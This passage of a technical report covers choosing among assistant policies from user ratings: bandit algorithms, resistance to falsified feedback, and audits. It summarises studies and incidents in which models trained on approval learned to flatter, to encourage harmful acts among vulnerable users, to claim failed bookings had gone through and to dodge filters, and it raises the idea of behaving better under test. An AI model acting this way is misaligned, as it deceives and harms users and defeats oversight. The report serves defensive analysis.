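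If the ten policies are equally good, the company loses nothing by picking the one with the highest score, although it will expect too much from it. But it can lose by comparing the winner with a default it already knows well. Suppose Concise has a long record at 71%, and ten newcomers all have a true success rate of 68%. The best newcomer's score averages 72.6%, and at least one newcomer beats 71% in 82% of such trials, so the company would usually replace Concise with something worse. The company can reduce this risk by testing the winner again on fresh requests and ignoring its first score. With another 230 ratings, the winner would beat 71% only about one time in six.

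When the candidates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true success rates vary as much as the noise in their scores (a standard deviation of 0.03 each), about half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. A bandit algorithm corrects this overestimate by itself as new results arrive, just as it corrects a prior that is too high.

### A habit that pleases

Suppose again that employees approve every real success, but that they now also approve 35% of Friendly's failures because of its warmth. Friendly's approval rate is then 60% + 0.35 × 40% = 74%, ahead of Concise's 71%, so a faultless selector picks Friendly. About 3,500 ratings of each policy would usually be enough to detect this 3-point lead.

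*Feedback gaming* is behaviour by a policy that raises its score without raising its quality. It doesn't require intent. Friendly may have learned to be warm because its training rewarded warmth.

Choosing by topic happens to help in this example. If Friendly gets 74% approval on both topics, Concise still beats it on drafting with 80%, and Detailed beats it on code with 75%. But a selector would need about 30,000 ratings of each policy to reliably detect Detailed's 1-point lead on code.

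### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such habits can go when training rewards them. They started with a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, another language model played users who talked to the first model and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the first model to produce more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

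The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. In another, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The other two were about risky personal choices and political opinions. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

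At first, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of such users to 2% in the conversations about temptations and included hints about each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and still gave the other users appropriate advice. It also did this when the hints didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

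One of the two main remedies the researchers tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxicity. An operator who relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked. Even without the safety examples, the test results often did not change after the harmful training, and they did not change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

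The other remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of making one, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which is harder for a judge to recognise as a problem.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harmful answers. The researchers also call the setup for risky choices unrealistic. The results therefore don't show how many real people would give such ratings, but they do show that a simple training method can find and exploit a small group who would. Larger models from another family, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

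### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Ratings from real users contributed to a milder failure of the same kind, the flattering GPT-4o update described earlier. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began rolling back the update on Monday.

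In its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its second, on 2 May, OpenAI still considered the thumbs data in its training reward useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

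The A/B test before launch used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the same kind of reaction helped to train the model and then to approve it. If training teaches a policy to collect thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will probably favour that policy. OpenAI's own, less specific explanation is that the A/B tests lacked the right signals. Neither account gives figures for how much the thumbs data contributed.

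OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It had also decided to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only if flattery eventually makes users less satisfied.

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but managers overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Return visits measure quality even less directly than a thumbs-up does, because people also come back to things that are bad for them.

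The Decoder reports that the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and that nine went to hospital and three died. These figures don't show how many crises the April update caused, if any. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) dates one of the first warning signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Because these emails came before the April update, rolling it back may have left part of the problem in place.

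### How people rate flattery

Controlled studies have found that flattery raises approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average than non-sycophantic ones, both in imagined situations and in live conversations.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four fixed versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions, a setup close to a selector's pool of candidates. The objective version put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, another was strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. They tested accuracy with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on a five-point scale.

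| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

A selector that used these satisfaction ratings would reject the most accurate version. The ratings would also provide little basis for choosing the baseline over the strongly sycophantic version, since Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the two versions' ratings. All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions when nobody argued with them, so an ordinary ability test wouldn't distinguish them.

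The study measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so it doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have rated the objective version lower because of how it disagreed. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. A language model graded the final emails about equally good whichever version people had used, so choosing the flattering version may do little harm for simple drafting.

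Flattery may also cause harm outside the conversation that people are rating. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one, but were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the measure was exploratory. A selector that learned only from ratings of each conversation would receive the higher helpfulness ratings but no data on satisfaction with real-world interactions.

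In another experiment by the same researchers, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabeled and in random order, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. Its supporters tended to explain their choice by how well it understood them and how easy it was to talk to, whereas objective advice was a more common reason among people who picked the challenging AI.

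### Selection pressure and training pressure

Selecting among fixed policies gives feedback much less influence than training does. Choosing once among $N$ policies conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of feedback, because the only outcome is which policy won. For three policies, this is about 1.6 bits, even if the selector used a million ratings. With training, thousands of ratings can together produce behaviour that no earlier version had. A selector could have ended up with a policy that talks users out of a booking only if one of the candidates already did so.

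Selection can still do harm despite this limit. A single choice can send every request to Friendly, a loss of 11 percentage points. A company can also add a flattering policy unintentionally. The baseline in Naveed and Fain's study agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of questions, where 50% would be neutral.

The limit also weakens if the company repeats the process. Suppose that every week it makes ten variants of the current policy and keeps the one with the most approval as the starting point for the next ten. Each choice conveys up to 3.3 bits, which adds up to as much as about 170 bits over a year. Selection then works like slow training, and could produce a policy that is better at flattery.

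Choosing separately for each user also gives feedback more influence. With 1,000 employees and three policies, the choices can convey up to about 1,600 bits. They still can't create new behaviour, but they can determine which employees get Friendly, the flattering policy. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 employees approve everything Friendly writes, while the others approve only real successes. Friendly's overall approval is 60.8%, so a selector that makes one choice for everyone keeps Concise. A selector that learns each person's taste would give Friendly to those 20 after each of them had rated each policy about 20 times. Their success rate would fall from 71% to 60%, but nobody would notice because the company's overall rate would drop by only 0.2 points.

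This is an inference, because Williams and colleagues found such targeting when they trained a model, not when they selected among fixed ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose for themselves. Personal selection can also reduce the harm when most people like flattery. If the 54.6% majority in that study had decided for everyone, all 500 people would have got the sycophantic AI, instead of the 273 who chose it. This matters in practice because OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by planning to let users choose from several default personalities.

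### Candidates that inflate their own scores

So far, this report has assumed that each candidate behaves the same way whether or not the company is testing it. Research on *strategic arms* drops this assumption. "Arm" is the bandit literature's term for a candidate, after the levers of slot machines, and a strategic arm adjusts its results to get used more often.

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) models a setting where each arm can falsify its own results, but not those of other arms, by a limited total amount $B$ over the whole run. For example, a restaurant might give some customers a free dish in return for a better rating.

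A limited amount of inflation can't keep a bad candidate in the lead for long. Suppose someone can turn 100 of Friendly's failures into successes. After $n$ uses, its apparent success rate is about $0.60 + 100/n$, which stays above Concise's 71% only until $n$ reaches about 909. By then, the company has lost 909 × 0.11 = 100 successes. More generally, a candidate with gap $\Delta$ can stay ahead for about

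$$n \le \frac{B}{\Delta}$$

uses, each of which costs $\Delta$, so the total loss is about $B$.

Feng and colleagues prove that this holds approximately for three common algorithms. With UCB, each inferior candidate adds at most about $3B$ or the usual $\ln T$ term to the regret, whichever is larger. For Thompson sampling the multiplier is 6, and ε-greedy has a similar bound. They also prove that the loss can grow in proportion to $B$. In their simulations with three arms, Thompson sampling lost the least.

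Against UCB, an arm does best by using its whole allowance as early as possible. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, this means turning every failure into a success until the allowance runs out. Friendly would appear to succeed on all of its first 250 or so requests, which ought to make an operator suspicious.

These findings are much more reassuring than those of Jun and colleagues, whose attacker could lower the best candidate's results until the selector almost stopped using it. But the selector keeps using a candidate whose results are inflated, and each unaltered result reduces the effect of the inflation.

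*Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to selectors that choose several candidates at once. Its version of UCB requires knowing the largest amount by which any candidate can falsify its results. Dong, Li and colleagues describe this as an improvement on Feng and colleagues' UCB, which they say requires knowing how much each candidate has already falsified. That seems to be a misreading, since Feng and colleagues' UCB uses only the average score that the selector observes.

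None of this protects against flattery, because a policy can keep flattering users indefinitely. Friendly's approval rate is 14 percentage points higher than it deserves, which adds 1,400 false successes over 10,000 requests. With $B = 1{,}400$, the bound of $3B$ allows a loss of 4,200, which is more than the 1,100 that would be lost by using Friendly for every request.

### Candidates that slacken after the trial

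*Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies arms that change their actual performance. Its main example is an online labour market, where a worker wants as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible. The platform sees the true quality of each job, but a worker can do careful work at first and careless work later.

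Rules that commit to a policy after a trial period fail against such workers. Esmaeili and colleagues give two examples, Successive Elimination and explore-then-commit, which runs a fixed trial and then commits to the winner. Suppose the company tries each staff policy 290 times. Detailed succeeds on 80% of its requests during the trial, wins, and then falls to 50%. Over the remaining 9,130 of 10,000 requests, the company gets about 1,900 fewer successes than it would have with Concise.

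A selector that keeps updating its averages would react sooner. Detailed finishes the trial 26 successes ahead of what Concise would have achieved, then loses that lead over about 124 requests at a 50% success rate. The selector then switches to Concise, apart from occasional exploration.

Esmaeili and colleagues prove a general version of this for UCB and ε-greedy. They assume at least one arm is honest, meaning it never performs below its natural level. Whatever the other arms do, the platform's total reward is then at least what the best honest arm would have earned alone, minus an amount that becomes negligible over a long run.

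The guarantee covers the total, so it doesn't rule out a long bad period after a long good one. If Detailed first succeeded on 80% of 10,000 requests, it could then succeed on only 50% of about 4,300 more before its average fell to 71%. Giving old results less weight would shorten this period.

Competition helps keep performance high, but only up to a point. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that no algorithm with low regret can make constant best effort an arm's best strategy in every situation. An arm that is better than all its rivals can save effort by doing only slightly better than the runner-up. If several arms can reach the top level, however, UCB and ε-greedy have an equilibrium in which those arms all perform at that level. This result assumes arms can't see which other arms the selector is using. They note that in an earlier model without this restriction, arms could tacitly collude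 and leave the selector with almost nothing.

### Whether trained policies fit these models

A strategic arm keeps track of its past results and adjusts its behaviour to get chosen more often. A language model with fixed weights usually fits this description poorly. Unless someone gives it a memory or a record of its ratings, it has no information about how often the selector has used it or whether it is ahead. It also gains nothing from being used and has no obvious reason to save effort.

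A supplier fits much better, because it earns money from each request, can see how much traffic it receives, and can replace the model behind the same name with a cheaper one after winning the trial. Feng and colleagues' model applies if the supplier pays for some favourable ratings, and Esmaeili and colleagues' model applies if it lowers the quality of the service.

Even so, a fixed policy can behave differently after a trial if the requests look different. Trial requests might be unusually tidy, for example, or mention a test. Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can teach a model to treat people differently based on small hints, without anyone planning it. A model could in principle also learn to respond to hints of a trial, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly when those hints were present. Their experiment used hints about the user, so it doesn't show how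 likely this is.

For the staff assistant, the company can still reasonably hold a short trial and then commit to one policy if it runs the policies itself, keeps their weights fixed and tests them on ordinary requests. If an outside supplier runs one of the policies, the company should keep scoring that policy's results after the trial and remain able to switch.

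## Selection algorithms that tolerate some false feedback

An attacker who flips fewer than a thousand ratings can make UCB use the wrong policy for almost all of a million requests. *Corruption-robust* algorithms aim to make the loss grow only gradually with the amount of false feedback. Their guarantees depend on the *corruption budget* $C$, an upper limit on the total change that false feedback makes to the scores. Turning a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down changes a score from 1 to 0, so a budget of 100 allows 100 flipped ratings.

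A fixed number of false ratings matters less as honest ones accumulate. If Concise and Detailed have $n$ ratings each, 100 flipped ratings can move the difference between their averages by at most $100/n$. With 2,000 ratings each, that is 0.05, enough to reverse Concise's true lead of 0.03. With 5,000 each, it is 0.02, which would reduce Concise's expected lead to 0.01 but not reverse it. Chance would then put Detailed ahead about one time in seven.

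### Widening the uncertainty bonus

The simplest defence is to add $C/n$ to each candidate's uncertainty bonus. UCB's total becomes

$$\bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}} + \frac{C}{n_t(a)}$$

If someone lowers Concise's average with false feedback, the extra term offsets this, so the selector keeps trying Concise. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2024) does much the same for Thompson sampling by raising the centre of each belief by $C/(n+1)$.

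Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, widen the confidence intervals that Successive Elimination uses to drop candidates. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, later proved a tighter bound for this method. With $K$ candidates, its regret in true scores is at most of order

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)} + KC$$

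The second term doesn't depend on the gaps, because a candidate with a small gap stays in the test longer but loses fewer successes per use. Suppose $C = 100$, all ratings are honest and we ignore chance. Friendly's interval separates from Concise's when $2\times 100/n$ falls below the gap of 0.11, after about 1,820 uses. Detailed's takes about 6,670 uses. By the time each policy separates, it has produced 200 fewer successes than Concise would have in the same number of uses.

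The company loses those 400 successes even if nobody cheats. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, identify this as a weakness, along with excessive caution when $C$ is large. They suggest capping the extra term at 1. The rule is also twice as cautious as it needs to be when comparing two policies, because it allows for the attacker using the whole budget on each.

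### Hiding which copy learns from a rating

Lykouris and colleagues also have a method that works without knowing $C$. It runs several copies of Successive Elimination, called layers, and picks one at random for each request, so an attacker can't predict which copy will learn from the next rating.

A simplified version runs two copies of the selection algorithm and assumes a known budget of $C$ false ratings. The fast copy handles most requests, and the slow copy handles a random one in $C$. If $C$ is 100 and 100 ratings are false, the slow copy receives about one of them on average, so it needs only slightly wider confidence intervals. Whenever the slow copy drops a candidate, the fast copy must drop it too.

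1. Create about $\log_2 T$ layers, each with its own averages and its own list of remaining candidates.
2. For each request, pick layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and give any leftover probability to layer 1.
3. Use the candidate that this layer has tried least among those it still has, and update only this layer's averages.
4. If a candidate's interval now lies entirely below another's, drop it from this layer and from every faster one.
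5. If the chosen layer has no candidates left, use one from the fastest layer that still has some.

With 100 false ratings, layer 7 handles one request in 128 and receives less than one false rating on average. Faster layers may wrongly drop Concise, but layer 7 will eventually drop Detailed and Friendly everywhere below it, which leaves Concise in use. With probability $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

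$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta(a)}\cdot\log(KT/\delta)$$

Lykouris and colleagues define regret using the falsified scores, but they note that the same guarantee holds for regret measured with the true scores, since the two differ by at most $C$.

This method is too slow for the staff assistant. Telling Concise from Friendly takes 290 ratings of each policy, and layer 7 would need about 111,000 rated requests to collect them. The bound is also weak when candidates are close, because it divides $C$ by the gap. For a budget of 100, the part that depends on $C$ is about 12,700 even without the logarithms, while using Friendly for all of 10,000 requests would lose only 1,100 successes.

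### Giving every candidate another chance

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, avoid dividing $C$ by the gap. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops a candidate for good. It works in periods called epochs, which grow roughly fourfold each time. In epoch $m$, it plans to use candidate $a$ about

$$n_a^m = \frac{\lambda}{\bigl(\hat\Delta_a^{m-1}\bigr)^2}$$

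times, where $\hat\Delta_a^{m-1}$ is the gap it estimated from the previous epoch's ratings and $\lambda$ is a constant. It chooses candidates at random in these proportions. A candidate with an estimated gap of 0.5 still gets $4\lambda$ uses, so it can recover if false ratings caused the poor estimate. The regret in true scores is at most of order

$$KC + \sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}\log\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\right)$$

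False feedback adds only $KC$ because its effect fades. In the proof, the influence of an old false rating on the estimated gaps falls by a factor of eight with each epoch. Since the epochs grow by a factor of about four, the resulting loss roughly halves each epoch, so its total is a fixed multiple of the amount falsified.

However, the constants are impractical. With three policies, a 5% failure probability and a million rated requests, the published $\lambda$ is about 9,400, so BARBAR would use all three policies equally for the first 28,000 ratings.

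Some loss proportional to $C$ is unavoidable. Suppose one candidate always succeeds, another always fails, and an attacker makes them look identical for the first $C$ requests. Any algorithm can only guess during those requests, so it loses about $C/2$ successes.

### Algorithms for both honest and hostile conditions

*Best-of-both-worlds* algorithms have low regret when scores follow stable averages and still keep a guarantee when scores change arbitrarily, without knowing in advance which will happen. A leading example is Tsallis-INF, which Seldin developed with Julian Zimmert. Like EXP3, it divides each observed loss by the propensity and adds the result to the candidate's running total $L_a$. It then chooses candidate $a$ with probability

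$$p_a = \frac{4}{\eta^2(L_a-x)^2}$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. A candidate's probability therefore falls more slowly than under EXP3 as its losses mount. If $\eta = 2/\sqrt t$ and the totals match the true success rates after 10,000 ratings, Concise has a probability of 93%, Detailed 6% and Friendly 0.7%. With the value of $\eta$ used earlier, EXP3 would give Friendly about 1 in 14,000.

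Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, sets out what this achieves. In fully hostile conditions, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$. When most feedback is honest, it is at most of order

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)} + \sqrt{C\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}}$$

Ito also proves that no algorithm can improve much on the square root. This guarantee is consistent with the unavoidable loss of order $C$ because Ito measures regret in falsified scores. Converting to true scores can add up to $2C$ to the regret, so the guarantee again grows in proportion to $C$.

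For the staff assistant, true scores are the right measure, because a false thumbs-down doesn't make the answer any worse. Falsified scores would be the right measure if the attacker actually made the service worse for employees, for instance by slowing the model down. EXP3's bound of 257 successes is also measured on falsified scores, so if false ratings make Detailed look best, EXP3 can stay within its bound by using Detailed.

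The table shows how much a budget of 100 adds to each bound for the three staff policies, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Needs to know $C$ | Added regret | For $C = 100$ | Scores used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widened elimination | Yes | $KC$ | 300 | True |
| Layered elimination | No | $KC\sum 1/\Delta$ | 12,700 | Falsified (true adds at most $C$) |
| BARBAR | No | $KC$ | 300 | True |
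| Tsallis-INF | No | $\sqrt{C\sum 1/\Delta}$ | 65 | Falsified (true adds at most $2C$) |

### Why cheap attacks still work

These guarantees do not contradict Ma and Zhou's proof that a small attack can mislead any no-regret algorithm, because the proofs differ in what the attacker knows and in how the attacker's budget is measured.

For layered elimination, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF, the attacker has to prepare a false score for each candidate before the selector makes its random choice. The budget counts the largest change in each round, even if the selector then uses a different candidate:

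$$C' = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\bigl|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)\bigr|$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is the true score and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the falsified one. Ma and Zhou's attacker sees the choice first, and the budget counts only changes to the result of the candidate in use:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl|\tilde r_t(a_t)-r_t(a_t)\bigr|$$

The earlier attack makes Detailed win over a run of one million requests by lowering Concise's apparent success rate from 71% to 48%. The attacker flips at most about 970 of the ratings that the selector receives. If prepared changes also count, the attacker has to falsify Concise's result on 23% of all requests, whether or not the selector uses Concise, so the budget $C'$ is at least 230,000. A guarantee of order $KC'$ then permits a loss of 690,000 successes. The company loses about 30,000 successes to the attack, which is consistent with the guarantee.

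Ma and Zhou's proof depends more on how false scores are counted than on when the attacker chooses them. Their attacker could choose every false score before the first request and still need only a small budget, because scores that the selector never receives don't count toward it.

Choosing at random does not protect a selector from an attacker who sees its choice before corrupting the feedback. Wang and colleagues point out that such an attacker can respond to the choice directly, so the guarantees of BARBAR, EXP3 and best-of-both-worlds algorithms no longer apply.

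For a deployed assistant, it is more realistic to assume that the attacker sees which policy the algorithm chose, because employees read an answer before they rate it. Xu and colleagues make the same point about malicious users of recommendation systems. Hiding the policy's name would help little if employees can recognise its style. A script that marks down a random tenth of all approved answers without reading them better fits the model in which the attacker does not see the choice, but it would lower every policy's average by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged.

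These proofs are too pessimistic for the staff assistant in one respect, because they assume the attacker can change anyone's rating, while an ordinary employee can falsify only their own.

### The cost of not knowing the budget

Widened intervals work even against an attacker who sees the choice, provided the company knows a valid limit on $C$. Wang and colleagues prove that the added loss of order $KC$ is the best possible against this attacker. If the company doesn't know such a limit, their algorithm has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$. For three policies and 100 false ratings, $KC$ is 300 and $KC^2$ is 30,000. With constants and logarithms left out, this regret bound over 10,000 requests exceeds the loss from always using Friendly once about 18 ratings are false.

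Two situations that produce the same ratings show why the attacker's budget matters. In the first, all feedback is honest, and Detailed succeeds on 68% of requests while Concise succeeds on 48%. In the second, Concise actually succeeds on 71%, but an attacker flips enough of its successes to make its success rate appear to be 48%. The selector behaves the same way in both. If it does well in the first, it rarely uses Concise, so the attacker in the second needs few flips. More generally, if an algorithm has regret $R$ with honest feedback, an attacker with a budget of order $R$ can make the algorithm's loss grow in proportion to $T$.

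A known limit on the number of flips lets the selector distinguish these situations. The attacker has to flip about 23 ratings for every 100 uses of Concise, so with a limit of 100 flips, the selector can rule out the second situation after about 435 uses, ignoring chance variation.

When the budget is unknown, Xu and colleagues assume a fixed value of $\sqrt{T\ln K/K}$. For three policies and 10,000 requests, this protects against about 60 false ratings, above which the guarantee is no longer useful.

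Not knowing the budget does much less harm when the attacker acts before the choice, and BARBAR doesn't need it. But *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that it still does some harm when setting prices for successive customers. No algorithm that isn't given $C$ can guarantee, with probability at least $1-1/T$, a loss of order $C$ plus a term that grows more slowly than $\log^2 T$. This is true even if the attacker picks the rounds to falsify in advance.

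Selectors that use context face the same problem, and their bounds also grow with the number of features, $d$. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) compares two bounds for an unknown budget and an attacker who acts before the choice. The part that depends on $C$ was of order $d^4C$ in the 2022 bound, and a 2023 method reduced it to $d^{3/2}C$ when contexts are independent draws from one distribution. With 11 features, the multiplier on $C$ falls from about 14,600 to 36.

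Recent work on attackers who see the choice often assumes that the budget is known. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, study models that pass a linear prediction through a curve, for example to keep a predicted success rate between 0 and 1. Their method gives less weight to ratings of unfamiliar kinds of request, where one false rating could change the model most. In the simplest linear case, the weight is

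$$w = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}}\right)$$

where the denominator is LinUCB's uncertainty bonus with its multiplier set to 1, and $c$ is a constant. In the earlier LinUCB example, this bonus was 0.45 for Detailed on code and 0.15 for Concise on drafting. With $c = 0.2$, the next rating of Detailed on code would count for 0.44 of a rating, while one of Concise on drafting would count in full.

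When the budget is known, false feedback adds at most order $d(1+\kappa)C$ to the regret in true scores. Kim and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $dC$. The factor $\kappa$ is large where the curve is nearly flat. For the usual logistic curve, it is at least 21 if predicted success rates can reach 95%. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) also assumes a known budget and leaves guarantees for an unknown one to future work.

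*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) uses a simulation to compare an ordinary method with a robust one that is given a valid limit on the amount of falsification. Over 20,000 rounds, the researchers falsified the results of one action in up to 1,000 rounds where it was the best choice. Without falsification, both methods had a regret of 0.76%. At the highest level of falsification, regret rose to 2.01% for the ordinary method and 1.33% for the robust one, which therefore avoided more than half of the extra loss.

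For the staff assistant, a reliable limit on false ratings would be more useful than a more elaborate algorithm. Suppose the company could keep false ratings to 20 a year and split its 1,200 ratings evenly between Concise and Detailed. On drafting, where each policy would get 420 ratings, 20 flipped ratings could shift the difference by at most 4.8 points, and the gap is 15. On code, where each would get 180, they could shift it by at most 11 points, and the gap is 25. Both leads would still be too large to attribute to chance.

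### When honest users prefer the wrong policy

In all these guarantees, the best candidate is the one with the highest average unaltered rating. In the earlier example, Friendly gets 74% approval to Concise's 71% because of its warmth. Nobody has falsified any ratings, so $C$ is zero and a corruption-robust algorithm will settle on Friendly.

Counting the undeserved approvals as false feedback doesn't solve this, because they make up 14% of Friendly's ratings however many ratings are collected. The allowance $C/n$ then never falls below 0.14, which is too large to distinguish Friendly from Concise.

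Friendly's ratings would look the same if it really succeeded on 74% of requests and employees judged every answer correctly. No selection algorithm can distinguish these cases using only the ratings, so the company needs other evidence of whether the answers were right.

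## Checks and limits around the selection algorithm

If Friendly earns 74% approval while succeeding on 60% of requests, the selector's records will look excellent. The company therefore needs safeguards that still work when the score is wrong. It should install them in roughly the order below, because the later ones use data that the earlier ones collect.

### A full log and a comparison group

For every request, the selector should save the context, the version of each available policy, the probability it gave each one, the policy it used and the raw reaction. The company needs the probabilities to evaluate other selectors from the log, and the raw reactions to recompute old scores after finding a fault in the scoring rule.

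Setting a minimum probability of 2% for each policy prevents any result from getting a weight above 50. Sending 2% of requests to Detailed and 2% to Friendly produces about 2.8 fewer successes per thousand requests than always using Concise. The assistant should also save a second copy of each rating at the moment of the click, somewhere the selector's maintainers can't edit. Comparing the copies would show whether anyone had flipped ratings on their way to the selector.

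The company should also send a random share of requests to the default, whatever the selector prefers. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the selector beats Concise alone. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 monthly requests go to Concise and the selector sends the rest to Friendly. If the company knew the true result of every request, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 2 points after a month, and the 11-point loss would be obvious. But if employees rate 1% of answers, the comparison group gets about five ratings a month, so the company has to check some of that group's answers itself.

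The group also helps diagnose drops in success. If success falls equally in both groups, the cause is probably harder requests rather than the selector. Assigning whole employees to the group, instead of single requests, gives less precise results but can reveal slow effects, such as people learning to write clearer requests by using Detailed.

### A cap on each account

In the earlier example, one employee could push Concise's average below Detailed's with 27 false thumbs-down in a year. If each account can contribute at most five ratings' worth of weight a year, the same attack takes six accounts. Under this cap, if someone leaves 50 ratings, each counts as a tenth of a rating. With 1,000 employees and 1,200 ratings a year, the cap removes little honest feedback unless a few people do most of the rating.

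A cap also helps the company set the corruption budget that widened confidence bonuses require. If at most four employees would cheat together, they can add at most 20 false ratings a year. But a department of 50 could still add 250, and on a public service an attacker can open new accounts. In the Chatbot Arena simulation, lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes. At five votes each, that would take 626 accounts, which may not be much of an obstacle if accounts are free.

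### Auditing a random sample

Neither the log nor the cap helps when honest people approve of bad answers. For that, the company has to draw answers at random, including unrated ones, and have people check them carefully without knowing which policy wrote them. The 95% margin of error for a success rate $q$ measured on $m$ answers is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}$$

For 400 of Friendly's answers, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points, so the audit would typically put Friendly's quality between 55% and 65%, far below its 74% approval. With 400 answers each from Concise and Detailed, however, the margin on the difference in their quality would be 6.4 points, twice the true gap. An audit of this size can expose a policy that wins undeserved approval, but it can't rank two policies of similar quality.

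The company can also use the audit to correct the score. Let $s_i$ be 1 if people approved answer $i$ and 0 if not, and let $q_i$ be the result of the trusted check. For a policy with $N$ answers, of which the company audited a random $m$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\text{audit}}(q_i-s_i)$$

The second term measures how much approval overstates quality. If all of Friendly's answers got a reaction, the formula would give 74% − 14% = 60% on average. With 10,000 answers and 400 audits, the margin would be about 3.5 points instead of 4.8, because the approval data still contains useful information.

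Most answers get no reaction, so the company could have a language model grade them all and use its grades as $s_i$. If the model disagreed with the trusted check on one answer in ten, equally often in each direction, 400 audits plus 10,000 model grades would give an estimate about as precise as 900 audits alone. The second term removes any bias in the model's grades.

The company needs a separate correction for each policy, since subtracting the same amount from all three would leave Friendly ranked first. If it chooses a policy for each topic, it needs a correction for each policy on each topic. It also has to repeat the audit after retraining a policy, because the new version may please people in a different way.

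### Why agreement among model judges can mislead

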